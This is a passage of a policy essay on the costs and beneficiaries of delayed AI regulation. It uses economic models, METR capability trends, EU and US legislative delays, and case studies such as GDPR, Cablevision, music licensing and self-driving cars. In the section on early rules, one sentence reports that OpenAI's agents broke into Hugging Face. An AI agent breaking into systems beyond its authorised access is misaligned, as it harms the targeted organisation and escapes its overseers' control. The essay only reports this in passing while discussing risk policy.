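Suppose schools are considering a tutoring program worth 10 a year to them, with a 40% chance of damaging pupils' learning, a loss of 30 a year. A one-year trial has an expected value of 10 − 12 = −2 in the first year, but it would reveal whether the damage is real. If the program is harmful, schools drop it. If it is safe, they keep it and gain 10 in the second year, which adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 to the expected value. Ignoring interest, the expected value over two years is +4, so the trial is worthwhile.

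If schools couldn't drop the program, the harmful case would bring a net loss of 20 in the second year too, lowering the expected value by 8 to −4. Gans finds that learning from use favours faster adoption when people can undo it. When they can't, an optimist should adopt more slowly than before, while a mild pessimist may still be right to try the technology on a small scale.

Gans's assumption that we learn about harms through use suits some harms better than others. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as effects that are hard to assess outside the market. The assumption is a poor guide to a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because the first evidence of harm could be an attack. Gans mostly discusses harms with precedents in earlier information technology.

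Learning from use also requires somebody to notice the harm. An employer that never compares rejection rates learns nothing from thousands of applications. The yearly assessments that Colorado postponed and then dropped would have produced some of that information. Gans's argument therefore supports early use of AI much more strongly when rules on testing and reporting also come early.

### A speed limit that can change

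*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a developer that learns both as it scales up a technology and as time passes, but cannot scale back down. The developer also cares less about the harm than the public does, or gains more from success.

Suppose a developer gains 1 if a stronger model proves safe and loses 1 if it does not, while the public gains 1 or loses 9. The developer will continue whenever it is at least 50% confident that the model is safe, but the public would want 90%. If months without an accident raise everyone's confidence from 60% to 80%, the developer continues throughout, though the public would have preferred it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, call this "weak optimism". They show that a simple tax on development can protect the public very poorly against it, and that a hard limit works better.

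In their 2026 paper, the limit becomes a cap that the regulator can revise as evidence arrives, and the developer decides how fast to go below it. If a developer more willing to take risks than the public slows down anyway, it has probably learned something that the public would want it to act on. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives the public the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer learns privately. If there are finitely many possible levels of technology, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

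The paper leaves open where to set the cap, who should set it and how to enforce it. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a cruder version, because its length would not depend on what evaluators found.

The concern about abandoned policies also applies to start dates. A company that expects a date to be postponed has less reason to prepare, and its lack of preparation then becomes an argument for postponing it.

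### Adding up a growing risk

None of these models gives the cost of leaving a rule unmade, but a simple sum gives a sense of it. Suppose a risk causes h units of expected harm a month at the start and doubles every d months. After t months the rate is h × 2^(t/d). Adding up that rate over a delay of T months gives:

total = h × (d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. If the risk stayed constant, the total would be h × T.

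The EU delayed its high-risk rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Suppose, for illustration, that recruitment software like the tool that rejected Marta was wrongly rejecting 100 people a month when the delay began.

| Wrongful rejections double every | Total over 16 months | Compared with a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,600 | 1 |
| 24 months | About 2,000 | 1.3 times |
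| 12 months | About 2,600 | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | About 4,600 | 2.9 times |
| 4 months | About 8,700 | 5.4 times |

When the rate of harm doubles every four months, more than half of the total harm from a delay falls in its last four months. Ending a delay at 12 months instead of 16 would therefore prevent more harm than the entire first year caused.

The harm from delay is only the harm that the rule would have prevented. If the EU's duties would have stopped 30% of the wrongful rejections, then with a six-month doubling time, about 1,400 more people would be wrongly rejected because of the delay.

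A growing risk also makes a better rule more valuable, which can favour waiting. Suppose legislators could pass a rule now that prevents 20% of the harm, or wait 16 months for one that prevents 40%. Over 32 months at a constant risk, the two choices prevent the same amount. If the risk doubles every six months, waiting prevents about 70% more, because most of the harm comes in the second 16 months. Passing the weaker rule now and replacing it with the stronger one later prevents even more. But that works only if the early rule doesn't make the later one harder to pass, and Dickinson worries that legislating early could do that.

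### What the EU gained from sixteen months

Legislators explained the delay in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The legislators wrote that starting on time risked raising costs so much that the original date was no longer justified.

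That argument is reasonable for duties such as testing a system's accuracy, where a company without a standard has to guess what will satisfy a regulator. It is weaker for other duties that moved to the same date. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to keep a system's logs or tell applicants that software is helping to assess them. Legislators could have started those duties on time and postponed the rest.

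The European Commission had first proposed that the duties begin within six or twelve months of its confirming that standards or other support were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The Commission's version would have adapted to new information, as Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, but that information would have concerned the readiness of the standards and support, not the level of risk. It could also have rewarded companies that helped to slow the standards down. A fixed date removes that reward, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same pressure to postpone in 2027.

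Some of the harm from the delay could continue after it ends, for as long as companies sell models released before the new start date. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before that date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore qualify for this exemption, whereas under the old date it would have had to comply from the beginning.

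The same law also shows that the EU can move quickly. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament and the Council added one, and it took effect on 2 December 2026.

According to the law firm Cooley, the rules that also stayed on schedule include the duties on general-purpose models that began in August 2025 and the powers to enforce them from August 2026. The EU kept its rules for the most capable models and postponed those for uses such as hiring and credit. Harm from hiring software probably grows with the number of employers who use it, so the slower rows of the table may fit the EU's delay better than the faster ones.

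The rows with faster growth are a closer fit for Britain's missing frontier bill. If the risk from frontier models doubled every six months, the total risk over the 29 months since ministers promised the bill would be about 8 times the total at constant risk. If it doubled every four months, the multiple would be about 30.

### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

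METR (2026) calculated in January that this horizon had doubled about every 196 days, or six and a half months, since 2019. At that rate, the formula gives a 16-month total about 2.7 times the constant-risk figure. The newest results, from 20 November, are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which adds that progress is getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months. That would make sense if recent progress has been faster than the average since 2019.

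Forecasters have had trouble keeping up. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five. But the plausible range for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and had timed people on only some of them. From May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

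The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

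A doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete may not always mean the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

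### Why capability is not risk

Measured capability is a poor substitute for h in the formula. METR's original tasks are well defined, and a computer can check the answers, which is seldom true of a real job or a real attack. The November update added tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on them. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

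Risk also depends on who uses a model, what safeguards the developer has added and how well the target can defend itself. A hospital that repairs its software faster with AI may be safer even as attackers' tools improve. Risk can jump even when capability grows steadily. If an attack requires ten hours of expert work, a model that can do two hours of such work may add almost no risk. After three doublings it can do sixteen hours, and the risk may be much greater.

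Capability and risk are most closely linked when weak capability is the main protection, as METR's reviewers judged it to be for Anthropic's models. A six-month doubling time for capability is therefore a reason to check the risk often, but it is not an estimate of how fast the risk is growing.

### How much proof to ask for

Legislators who wait for evidence may be acting sensibly, or they may be giving opponents a way to stall. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. Developers hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose, and there is less evidence of harms that are new or hard to measure. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay rules on their products.

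Tobacco is the clearest case. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Five years later, an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product". Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco until 2009.

Leaded petrol shows how an honest request for more study can have the same effect. After workers died making the additive in 1924, a US government committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research. Industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades. The United States did not finish removing lead from road fuel until 1996, and the damage to children's brains was irreversible.

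Early rules can go wrong too. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines, but the limits also applied to the first light motor cars until 1896. In the EU's AI Act, the definition of a "safety component" risked classing harmless systems as high-risk, as legislators admitted when they narrowed it in 2026. They also weakened a duty on companies to ensure that staff understood AI, partly because it burdened small firms. That duty had applied since February 2025, so legislators had some experience of it, but the complaints came from the companies it bound and don't show whether staff had learned anything.

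The prospect of a rule can also do harm. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo that found patents on medical implants fell 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. This counts against overly broad liability, but also against leaving the question open for years, since firms may hold back while victims gain no protection.

The 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 is harder to judge. Koh and Sanguanmoo think it looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. The families who sued over the deaths of chatbot users would dispute that the harm was not significant, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face soon after the paper appeared. The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence of whether the precaution was worth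 taking, since a 5% risk would lead to no disaster 19 times out of 20.

Casper and colleagues would begin with rules that produce evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. This answers much of the case for waiting, because such rules are less burdensome than a ban on release and legislators would learn from them whether a ban is needed. But disclosure still burdens small firms, and incident reports cannot warn of a disaster that no smaller incidents precede.

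How policymakers respond to missing evidence is therefore more informative than their demands for it. The expert report Newsom commissioned led to a law a year after his veto. British ministers set no date for a decision on copyright and refused the disclosure duty that would have produced evidence.

### Which harms can be undone

The stalled rules differ in how far a later law or a court could repair the harm done in the meantime:

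| Postponed or missing rule | Harm during the wait | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for AI training (copyright) | Owners lose fees | Largely, because developers can pay later, though removing a work from a trained model is difficult |
| EU rules on proving AI liability | Victims of financial loss or discrimination go without compensation | Partly, but new laws seldom cover old losses and evidence disappears |
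| Checks on hiring and credit tools | Qualified people lose jobs or loans | Seldom, because most never learn why |
| Digital replicas | Fake voices and images spread | Seldom completely, because copies remain |
| Federal product liability for chatbots | Some vulnerable users come to serious harm | No, when someone dies |
| Controls on frontier models | Thieves copy a model's weights, or a model helps cause a mass-casualty attack | No |

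Copyright harm is the most repairable. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement shows that money can reach owners years after the copying, although a small press that closes while waiting for a licence fee will not reopen when the money arrives.

Harm from hiring tools is harder to remedy than it looks, because a court could compensate Marta for one rejection only if she found out what happened. If nobody has to keep records during the delay, any that are missing will still be missing when a later law takes effect. A short law requiring companies only to keep test results and logs would leave most later options open at little cost.

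The case against delay is strongest for frontier models, even though the evidence on how likely a catastrophe is remains weakest there. If a legislature requires developers to protect their weights and the threat proves exaggerated, it can repeal the rule, and the developers will have lost some money. But if it waits and a thief copies the weights, no later law can get them back. A ban on releasing risky models needs better evidence than a security requirement, because a mistaken ban can do more harm by keeping useful products from the public.

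Governments do not prioritize rules this way, because a danger to the public does not necessarily make either side in a war of attrition give in sooner. British ministers have consulted and reported on copyright, where the harm from delay is the easiest in the table to repair, but have not introduced the frontier AI bill.

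## Whether delay favours established firms

Axel Voss said that only Big Tech gained when the European Commission withdrew its liability directive, whereas Dickinson expects Big Tech to gain when governments legislate. Each may be right about some rules, so it helps to ask which firms gain from which delays.

### Three hypotheses

There are three rival accounts of who gains:

- The deep-pockets hypothesis: delay favours established firms, which can pay for lawsuits and licences while the law is unsettled, and whose habits become the norms that legislators later copy.
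- The capture hypothesis: regulation favours established firms, which help to write it and can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Delay therefore helps entrants.
- The default hypothesis: delay favours whoever does better under the default than under the postponed rule, whether large or small.

If the deep-pockets hypothesis is right, entrants should close, sell themselves or struggle to raise money while a rule is pending. If the capture hypothesis is right, they should do well during the delay and do worse once the rule takes effect. Under the default hypothesis, a large firm can lose from delay and a small one can gain.

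One can test the default hypothesis only by working out whom the default suits before looking at who won. Otherwise, the hypothesis can explain any result. The most useful cases are those in which the default hurt a large firm or helped a small one, because the hypotheses predict different outcomes for them.

Some rights holders, such as Universal Music and News Corp, are established firms. Independent songwriters, like AI start-ups, can lose from delay because they cannot afford a long lawsuit or thousands of separate contracts.

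### Why an industry might want rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers, who share it, so an industry with political influence would rather have the state keep newcomers out. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that the federal deposit insurer had used its power over new banks to cut their rate of entry by 60%.

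One of Stigler's cases was the conflict between American railways and the lorries taking their freight. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of lorries. Texas and Louisiana allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more lorries, where the roads were better, and where railways carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from lorries. The rules followed the balance of interests in each state, and the railways did not win everywhere.

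Stigler's evidence on oil shows that the established firms a rule favours need not be the largest. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, its quotas favoured existing refiners over newcomers, but among existing refiners they favoured small ones. The smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest received only 3.8%. Stigler thought that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

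Stigler's critics think he claimed too much, as a retrospective in ProMarket argues. The economist Sam Peltzman kept a milder version, which Conversable Economist (2022) summarises. Even a rule that protects the public can weaken competition. Large drug companies, for example, can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe more easily than small ones. Many small American banks likewise disappeared after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 raised the cost of compliance.

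Legislators can avoid some of the burden on small firms by exempting them. California's SB 53, for example, exempts them from its main duties. Postponing such a law saves a start-up almost nothing, so the capture hypothesis applies better to rules that bind all firms.

### Web tracking after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds firms of every size that handle Europeans' personal data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) measured its effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor counts and other services. A program opened the home pages of 27,303 popular sites as if from France and recorded which suppliers each page contacted, first just before regulators could begin enforcing the law on 25 May 2018 and then 13 more times that year.

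The average site used 14.5 suppliers before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of about 15%. To see who lost business, the researchers used a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares. Four firms with 25% each score 2,500 (4 × 25²). If one grows to 40% and the others shrink to 20%, the index rises to 2,800, and a monopoly scores 10,000.

| Market | Before the deadline | One week after | Change one week after | Change by the end of 2018 |
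|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | 171 | +17% | +1% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25% | +6% |
| All suppliers except Google and Facebook | 46 | 43 | −6% | Not reported here |

Google and Facebook account for the rise in concentration. When a site used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, then dropped one, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Visitors' refusals of consent do not explain the rise, since concentration increased by similar amounts on sites with and without consent tools. The websites themselves chose the biggest suppliers, perhaps because those had better products or seemed legally safer.

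This supports the part of the capture hypothesis that says rules help large firms, although here websites shut out the small suppliers, not regulators as in Stigler's account. But the effect mostly faded within seven months. European regulators imposed no major fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have learned that they could bring suppliers back. Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected group of sites to compare with, and they trust their first-week figures most. The study therefore estimates the shock when the rule began much better than it estimates what full enforcement would have done.

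The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave firms two years to prepare, but most sites in the study waited, and about three quarters of the fall in suppliers came within days of the deadline. If companies also wait to comply with the EU's postponed AI duties, the extra 16 months will delay the shock to small suppliers without reducing it.

Some entrants gain from regulation because they sell compliance services. The average number of privacy-compliance suppliers per website more than doubled by the end of 2018, from a very low base. Postponing a rule hurts such firms. Start-ups that sell bias audits, for instance, lost potential customers when Colorado dropped its yearly assessments.

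### What share prices suggest

Share prices give an early sign of whom investors expect a rule to help. In an event study, researchers compare a share's move around an announcement with the move they would expect from the market's change. If a share that usually tracks the market rises 1.4% on a day when the market rises 1%, they attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to the news.

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, applies this method to April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Firms with both a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher returns around the announcement. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for firms with prior compliance experience. Differences in size, foreign exposure or lobbying did not explain it. Firms with a strong EU presence and growing AI work also raised the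 EU share of their revenue when their competitors had a weaker presence there.

These results support only part of the capture hypothesis. Investors expected the rule to help firms with experience of European regulation, which are not always the largest. Postponing the AI Act should then hurt those firms a little and help less experienced rivals, including foreign ones. But a study of share prices excludes most start-ups because they are not listed, and investors in 2021 were judging a draft that later changed a good deal.

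Share prices from November 2025, when the Commission proposed the delay, would be a more direct test. If investors still thought the act helped firms with European experience, those firms' shares should have fallen relative to the market. A rise would suggest that investors valued lower compliance costs more than that advantage.

European entrants may gain little from the delay. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, argues that a postponement would damage the EU's credibility as a rule-maker without giving its firms the scale or capital they lack. A Spanish maker of recruitment software saves on compliance until December 2027, but so do American competitors with more money to spend.

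Uncertain policy may also raise the cost of capital. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tracks news about four kinds of AI risk and tests whether shares that respond more strongly to each kind earn different returns. One kind affected returns, and news about it peaked mostly after policy events such as the passage of the AI Act and American executive orders. Investors apparently treat AI policy as a risk they cannot diversify away. If private investors do the same, the burden should fall hardest on start-ups, which need outside money to survive, while a company such as Google can pay for its research from profits.

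### Venture capital when copyright is unclear

A 2008 court case gives better evidence about start-ups. The cable company Cablevision had designed a video recorder that stored customers' programmes on the company's servers. Television and film companies sued, and a trial judge ruled against Cablevision in 2007. In August 2008 an appeals court reversed the ruling, which reassured investors in other companies that stored customers' files remotely.

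*Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) compares venture capital investment in cloud computing in America, where the Cablevision ruling applied, with investment in Europe, where it did not. Suppose American investment rose from $100 million to $190 million after the ruling, while European investment rose by 40%. Had American investment also risen by 40%, it would have reached $140 million, so they would attribute the remaining $50 million to the ruling. From the real data, Lerner and Rafert estimated that the Cablevision decision, together with opposing French and German rulings, brought American cloud firms an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion in investment over two and a half years.

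Before the ruling, investors had reason to stay away because record companies had sued the backers of the music-sharing service Napster as well as the company. The backers settled for more than $100 million, by one estimate. Start-ups might have avoided the danger by buying licences, but investors told Lerner and Rafert that negotiating them cost too much. A studio or record label with a large catalogue could therefore hold back entrants simply because the law was unclear.

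The European rulings help to separate the effects of legal uncertainty from those of an unfavourable law. In France, a start-up called Wizzgo launched an online recorder in May 2008. By November the courts had ruled against it, and it and similar firms stopped operating. French law was clearer than before, yet venture investment in cloud firms fell in France and Germany compared with the rest of the EU. If uncertainty had been the entrants' only problem, investment should have risen there too. The content of the rulings mattered at least as much as the clarity they brought, which fits the default hypothesis.

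By the same reasoning, British AI start-ups would gain from an early copyright decision only if it favoured them. The Startup Coalition supports a broad exception, which is consistent with this.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, paid for part of the study. The study also did not measure whether film and television companies invested less after losing the case, so the extra money for cloud firms may overstate the gain to the economy. The ruling did not settle the law for good. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, which let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet, and doubts about similar services returned.

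### One settlement, two balance sheets

Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion in the same week of September 2025 that it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Compare a start-up that has raised $50 million and has copied the same 482,000 books:

| Cost | Amount | Share of Anthropic's $13 billion | Share of the start-up's $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The settlement | $1.5 billion | 11.5% | 3,000% |
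| The legal minimum of $750 a book | $361.5 million | 2.8% | 723% |
| Buying second-hand copies at $15 each | $7.2 million | 0.06% | 14% |

Anthropic paid the equivalent of about a ninth of one funding round. The start-up would owe 30 times everything it had raised, and even the minimum damages would bankrupt it. It could afford to buy the books, but they would take a seventh of its money before scanning costs, and it would be relying on one trial judge's view that training on purchased books is lawful.

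The comparison exaggerates the difference in one respect, because a small company would probably copy fewer books. At $3,000 a book, 10,000 books would cost it $30 million, or 60% of its funds. Bankruptcy also limits what a start-up can lose, so authors would collect less and bear part of the cost. The risk affects the start-up earlier, when investors ask about copyright and decide not to fund it.

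The cost of defending a lawsuit can close a small firm. Ross Intelligence shut down because of the legal expenses of its dispute with Thomson Reuters, which could afford to continue the case.

### Song licences before 2018

The deadlocks over AI are too recent for anyone to see who gained, but an older dispute over music streaming has had time to produce results. In the United States, a streaming service needs permission for the recording, usually from a record company, and for the song itself, from its writers or their publishers. By law, song owners could not refuse a service a licence, and government-appointed judges set the rate, but the service had to notify the owner of each song. No complete public register of owners existed, and a service might carry 30 million songs, many with several writers.

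In 2006 a bill in Congress would have replaced these notices with a single blanket licence. Publishers, songwriters, digital music companies and broadcasters could not agree on the terms, and the bill never reached a vote of the full House. Streaming services grew anyway, often playing songs whose owners they had not found. From 2016 several of them sent the Copyright Office notices in bulk for tens of millions of songs. Under the law, a service that filed a notice this way owed no royalties on the song until its owner appeared in the office's records.

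Songwriters sued Spotify over unlicensed songs, and in 2017 it agreed to pay $43.4 million, about 1% of that year's revenue, to settle a class action. That December, members of the House introduced a bill that would bar claimants from seeking fixed damages in suits filed after 2017. Days later, on 29 December, the publisher Wixen sued Spotify for $1.6 billion.

Both sides now had reasons to settle the question, since services faced more and larger lawsuits and publishers wanted higher rates and an end to the bulk notices. In 2018 the House passed the Music Modernization Act by 415 votes to none. Since January 2021 a service has been able to buy one blanket licence, and a collective funded by the services finds the owners and pays them. The services first handed the collective $424 million in royalties they had never matched to an owner.

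Large services and large publishers did best while the dispute lasted. Spotify could afford its settlements, and the big publishers had staff to negotiate directly. Independent songwriters waited years for money, and a smaller service had to search for the same millions of owners with fewer people. This fits the deep-pockets hypothesis. But Spotify launched after the 2006 bill failed and became established under a default that let it stream first and pay later, which the hypothesis does not predict.

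The new law helped entrants, because a start-up can now license almost every song at once. It also favoured large publishers, because the collective may eventually divide unclaimed royalties according to publishers' market shares. Royalties owed to songwriters who could not be traced may therefore go to Universal and Sony, which would be consistent with Stigler's theory of regulation.

### Self-driving cars

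On 6 September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from setting their own rules on how self-driving cars are built and perform. It would also have let each manufacturer exempt up to 25,000 cars a year from federal safety standards, and later 100,000, instead of 2,500. Those standards assume a human driver, so a company generally needs an exemption to sell a car without a steering wheel.

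A Senate committee approved a similar bill that October, but several Democratic senators blocked it. Some thought its safety requirements were too weak. Trial lawyers and their allies also wanted it to ban forced arbitration, in which passengers who accept an app's terms must take any injury claim to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The companies and their opponents had not agreed by the end of 2018, and the bill lapsed. No version passed in the next three Congresses. House members took up a new one in early 2026, more than eight years after the first vote.

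Meanwhile, state law decided where driverless cars could run. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, needed no federal exemption because it fitted its equipment to ordinary cars with steering wheels. By early 2025 it was providing more than 200,000 paid rides a week. General Motors designed the Origin, a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, and asked for an exemption in 2022. It shelved the Origin in July 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty, and stopped funding its robotaxi business that December after spending more than $10 billion on it.

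The missing law was probably not the main reason General Motors failed at driverless cars. California suspended its permit to run them in October 2023, after one dragged an injured pedestrian. The existing limit on exemptions also did not stop every small firm. In 2020 the start-up Nuro received an exemption for up to 5,000 delivery vehicles over two years.

The default hypothesis fits this case best, because the default suited cars with ordinary controls, and General Motors, one of the world's largest carmakers, lost ground to Alphabet, a newcomer to transport. But Alphabet is far richer than General Motors and could fund Waymo through years of losses. Argo AI, which also used ordinary cars, closed in 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. Wealth seems to have mattered a great deal, while a strong position in the car market did not.

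### The cases side by side

The table applies the three hypotheses to these two disputes and to the AI rules that governments postponed, weakened or never made. The last column is a judgement about which hypothesis fits best.

| Case | Whom the default suited | Who gained | Who lost | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright and AI in Britain | Developers able to train abroad | Those developers, and publishers large enough to sell licences | Start-ups that must work in Britain, and most individual creators | Deep pockets |
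| AI training and US copyright | Developers able to pay for lawsuits | Those developers, and large rights holders with licences | Ross, and authors who had not registered their books | Deep pockets |
| California's AB 412 | All AI developers | Developers, especially small ones | Owners who cannot find out whether a developer used their work | Default or capture |
| The EU's AI liability directive | Companies that make or use AI | The same companies, large and small | Victims of discrimination or purely financial loss | Default |
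| The EU's high-risk duties | Firms that had not prepared | Those firms | Firms that had prepared, and people the systems reject | Default or capture |
| Colorado's AI Act | Employers and software makers | The same firms | Rejected applicants, and firms that had paid to comply | Default |
| California's SB 1047 | The largest AI developers | Most of them | People exposed to the risks it addressed | Default |
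| A federal override of state AI laws | States and safety groups | The same groups | Large developers that want one national rule | Default |
| A federal frontier law | Developers that officials have briefed on the unpublished review | Developers whose models officials approve quickly | Open-source developers | Deep pockets |
| Song licensing, 2006–18 | Services that streamed first and paid later | Large services and publishers | Songwriters nobody could trace, and small services | Deep pockets, with the default |
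| Self-driving cars, from 2017 | Makers of cars with ordinary controls | Waymo | Makers of cars without steering wheels | Default |

The dispute over state AI laws is the clearest evidence against the deep-pockets hypothesis, because delay leaves OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the richest firms affected, facing a growing number of state laws. AB 412 is a weaker counterexample, because its postponement helped large developers as well as small ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (Mullin, 2025) called the postponement a victory for innovation.

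The deep-pockets hypothesis is stronger where firms have to pay to use the default. Suppose a rule would cost any firm $2 million a year, and compare a start-up with $10 million in annual revenue and an established firm with $1 billion. If the default costs nothing, delay saves the start-up 20% of its revenue and the established firm 0.2%, as the capture hypothesis predicts. If the default instead brings $3 million a year in legal costs, delay costs each firm an extra $1 million a year, which is 10% of the start-up's revenue and 0.1% of the established firm's.

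The copyright disputes resemble the second version, because developers and rights holders both have to spend money to benefit from unsettled law, by training abroad, suing or negotiating. Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk duties are closer to the first, because an employer that ignored them during the delay paid nothing extra. The figures also suggest that small firms have more at stake than large ones in either direction, which may be why both sides in lobbying campaigns like to speak for start-ups.

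Large rights holders can use unsettled copyright law to secure business deals. Warner Music ended its lawsuits against the AI music start-ups Suno and Udio and planned to launch joint music-making platforms with them, according to PYMNTS. The start-ups gave up some independence in exchange for the partnership. Independent musicians whose songs had trained the same systems had no comparable way to make the start-ups negotiate.

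### Rules that passed and firms that never started

The table includes only cases with a long delay, a veto or a rule that never passed, which can distort the result. Suppose legislators consider 100 rules, of which 50 would hurt established firms and 50 would hurt entrants. Established firms stall 30 of the rules that would hurt them, and entrants stall 10 of the rules that would hurt them. Three quarters of the 40 stalled rules would have hurt established firms, so delay would seem to favour those firms strongly.

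That proportion would measure who can block a rule, but not whether waiting makes established firms stronger. It would also leave out the 60 rules that passed, 40 of which hurt entrants. Someone who studied only stalled rules could conclude that delay was the entrants' main problem, when legislation hurt them more often. A fair test would include disputes that governments settled quickly, as Japan did in 2018 when it allowed copying for machine learning under broad conditions.

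The table also omits firms that never started. Its "who lost" column leaves out a founder who could not raise money because of copyright risk and an illustrator who gave up before anyone offered a licence. Lerner and Rafert's method can detect some of these missing firms without a list of failures, because it compares total investment in places with different rules.

Even a complete list of who gained would not show what would have happened under the postponed rule. The leading AI developers might have pulled ahead anyway, because training a frontier model costs so much. The EU postponed duties on high-risk systems but kept those on general-purpose models, so researchers could compare investment in start-ups in the two groups before and after November 2025. If high-risk start-ups raised more relative to the others after the delay, that would support the capture hypothesis. The comparison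 would be imperfect, because investors' enthusiasm for general-purpose models changes for reasons unrelated to regulation, and many start-ups build high-risk products on those models.
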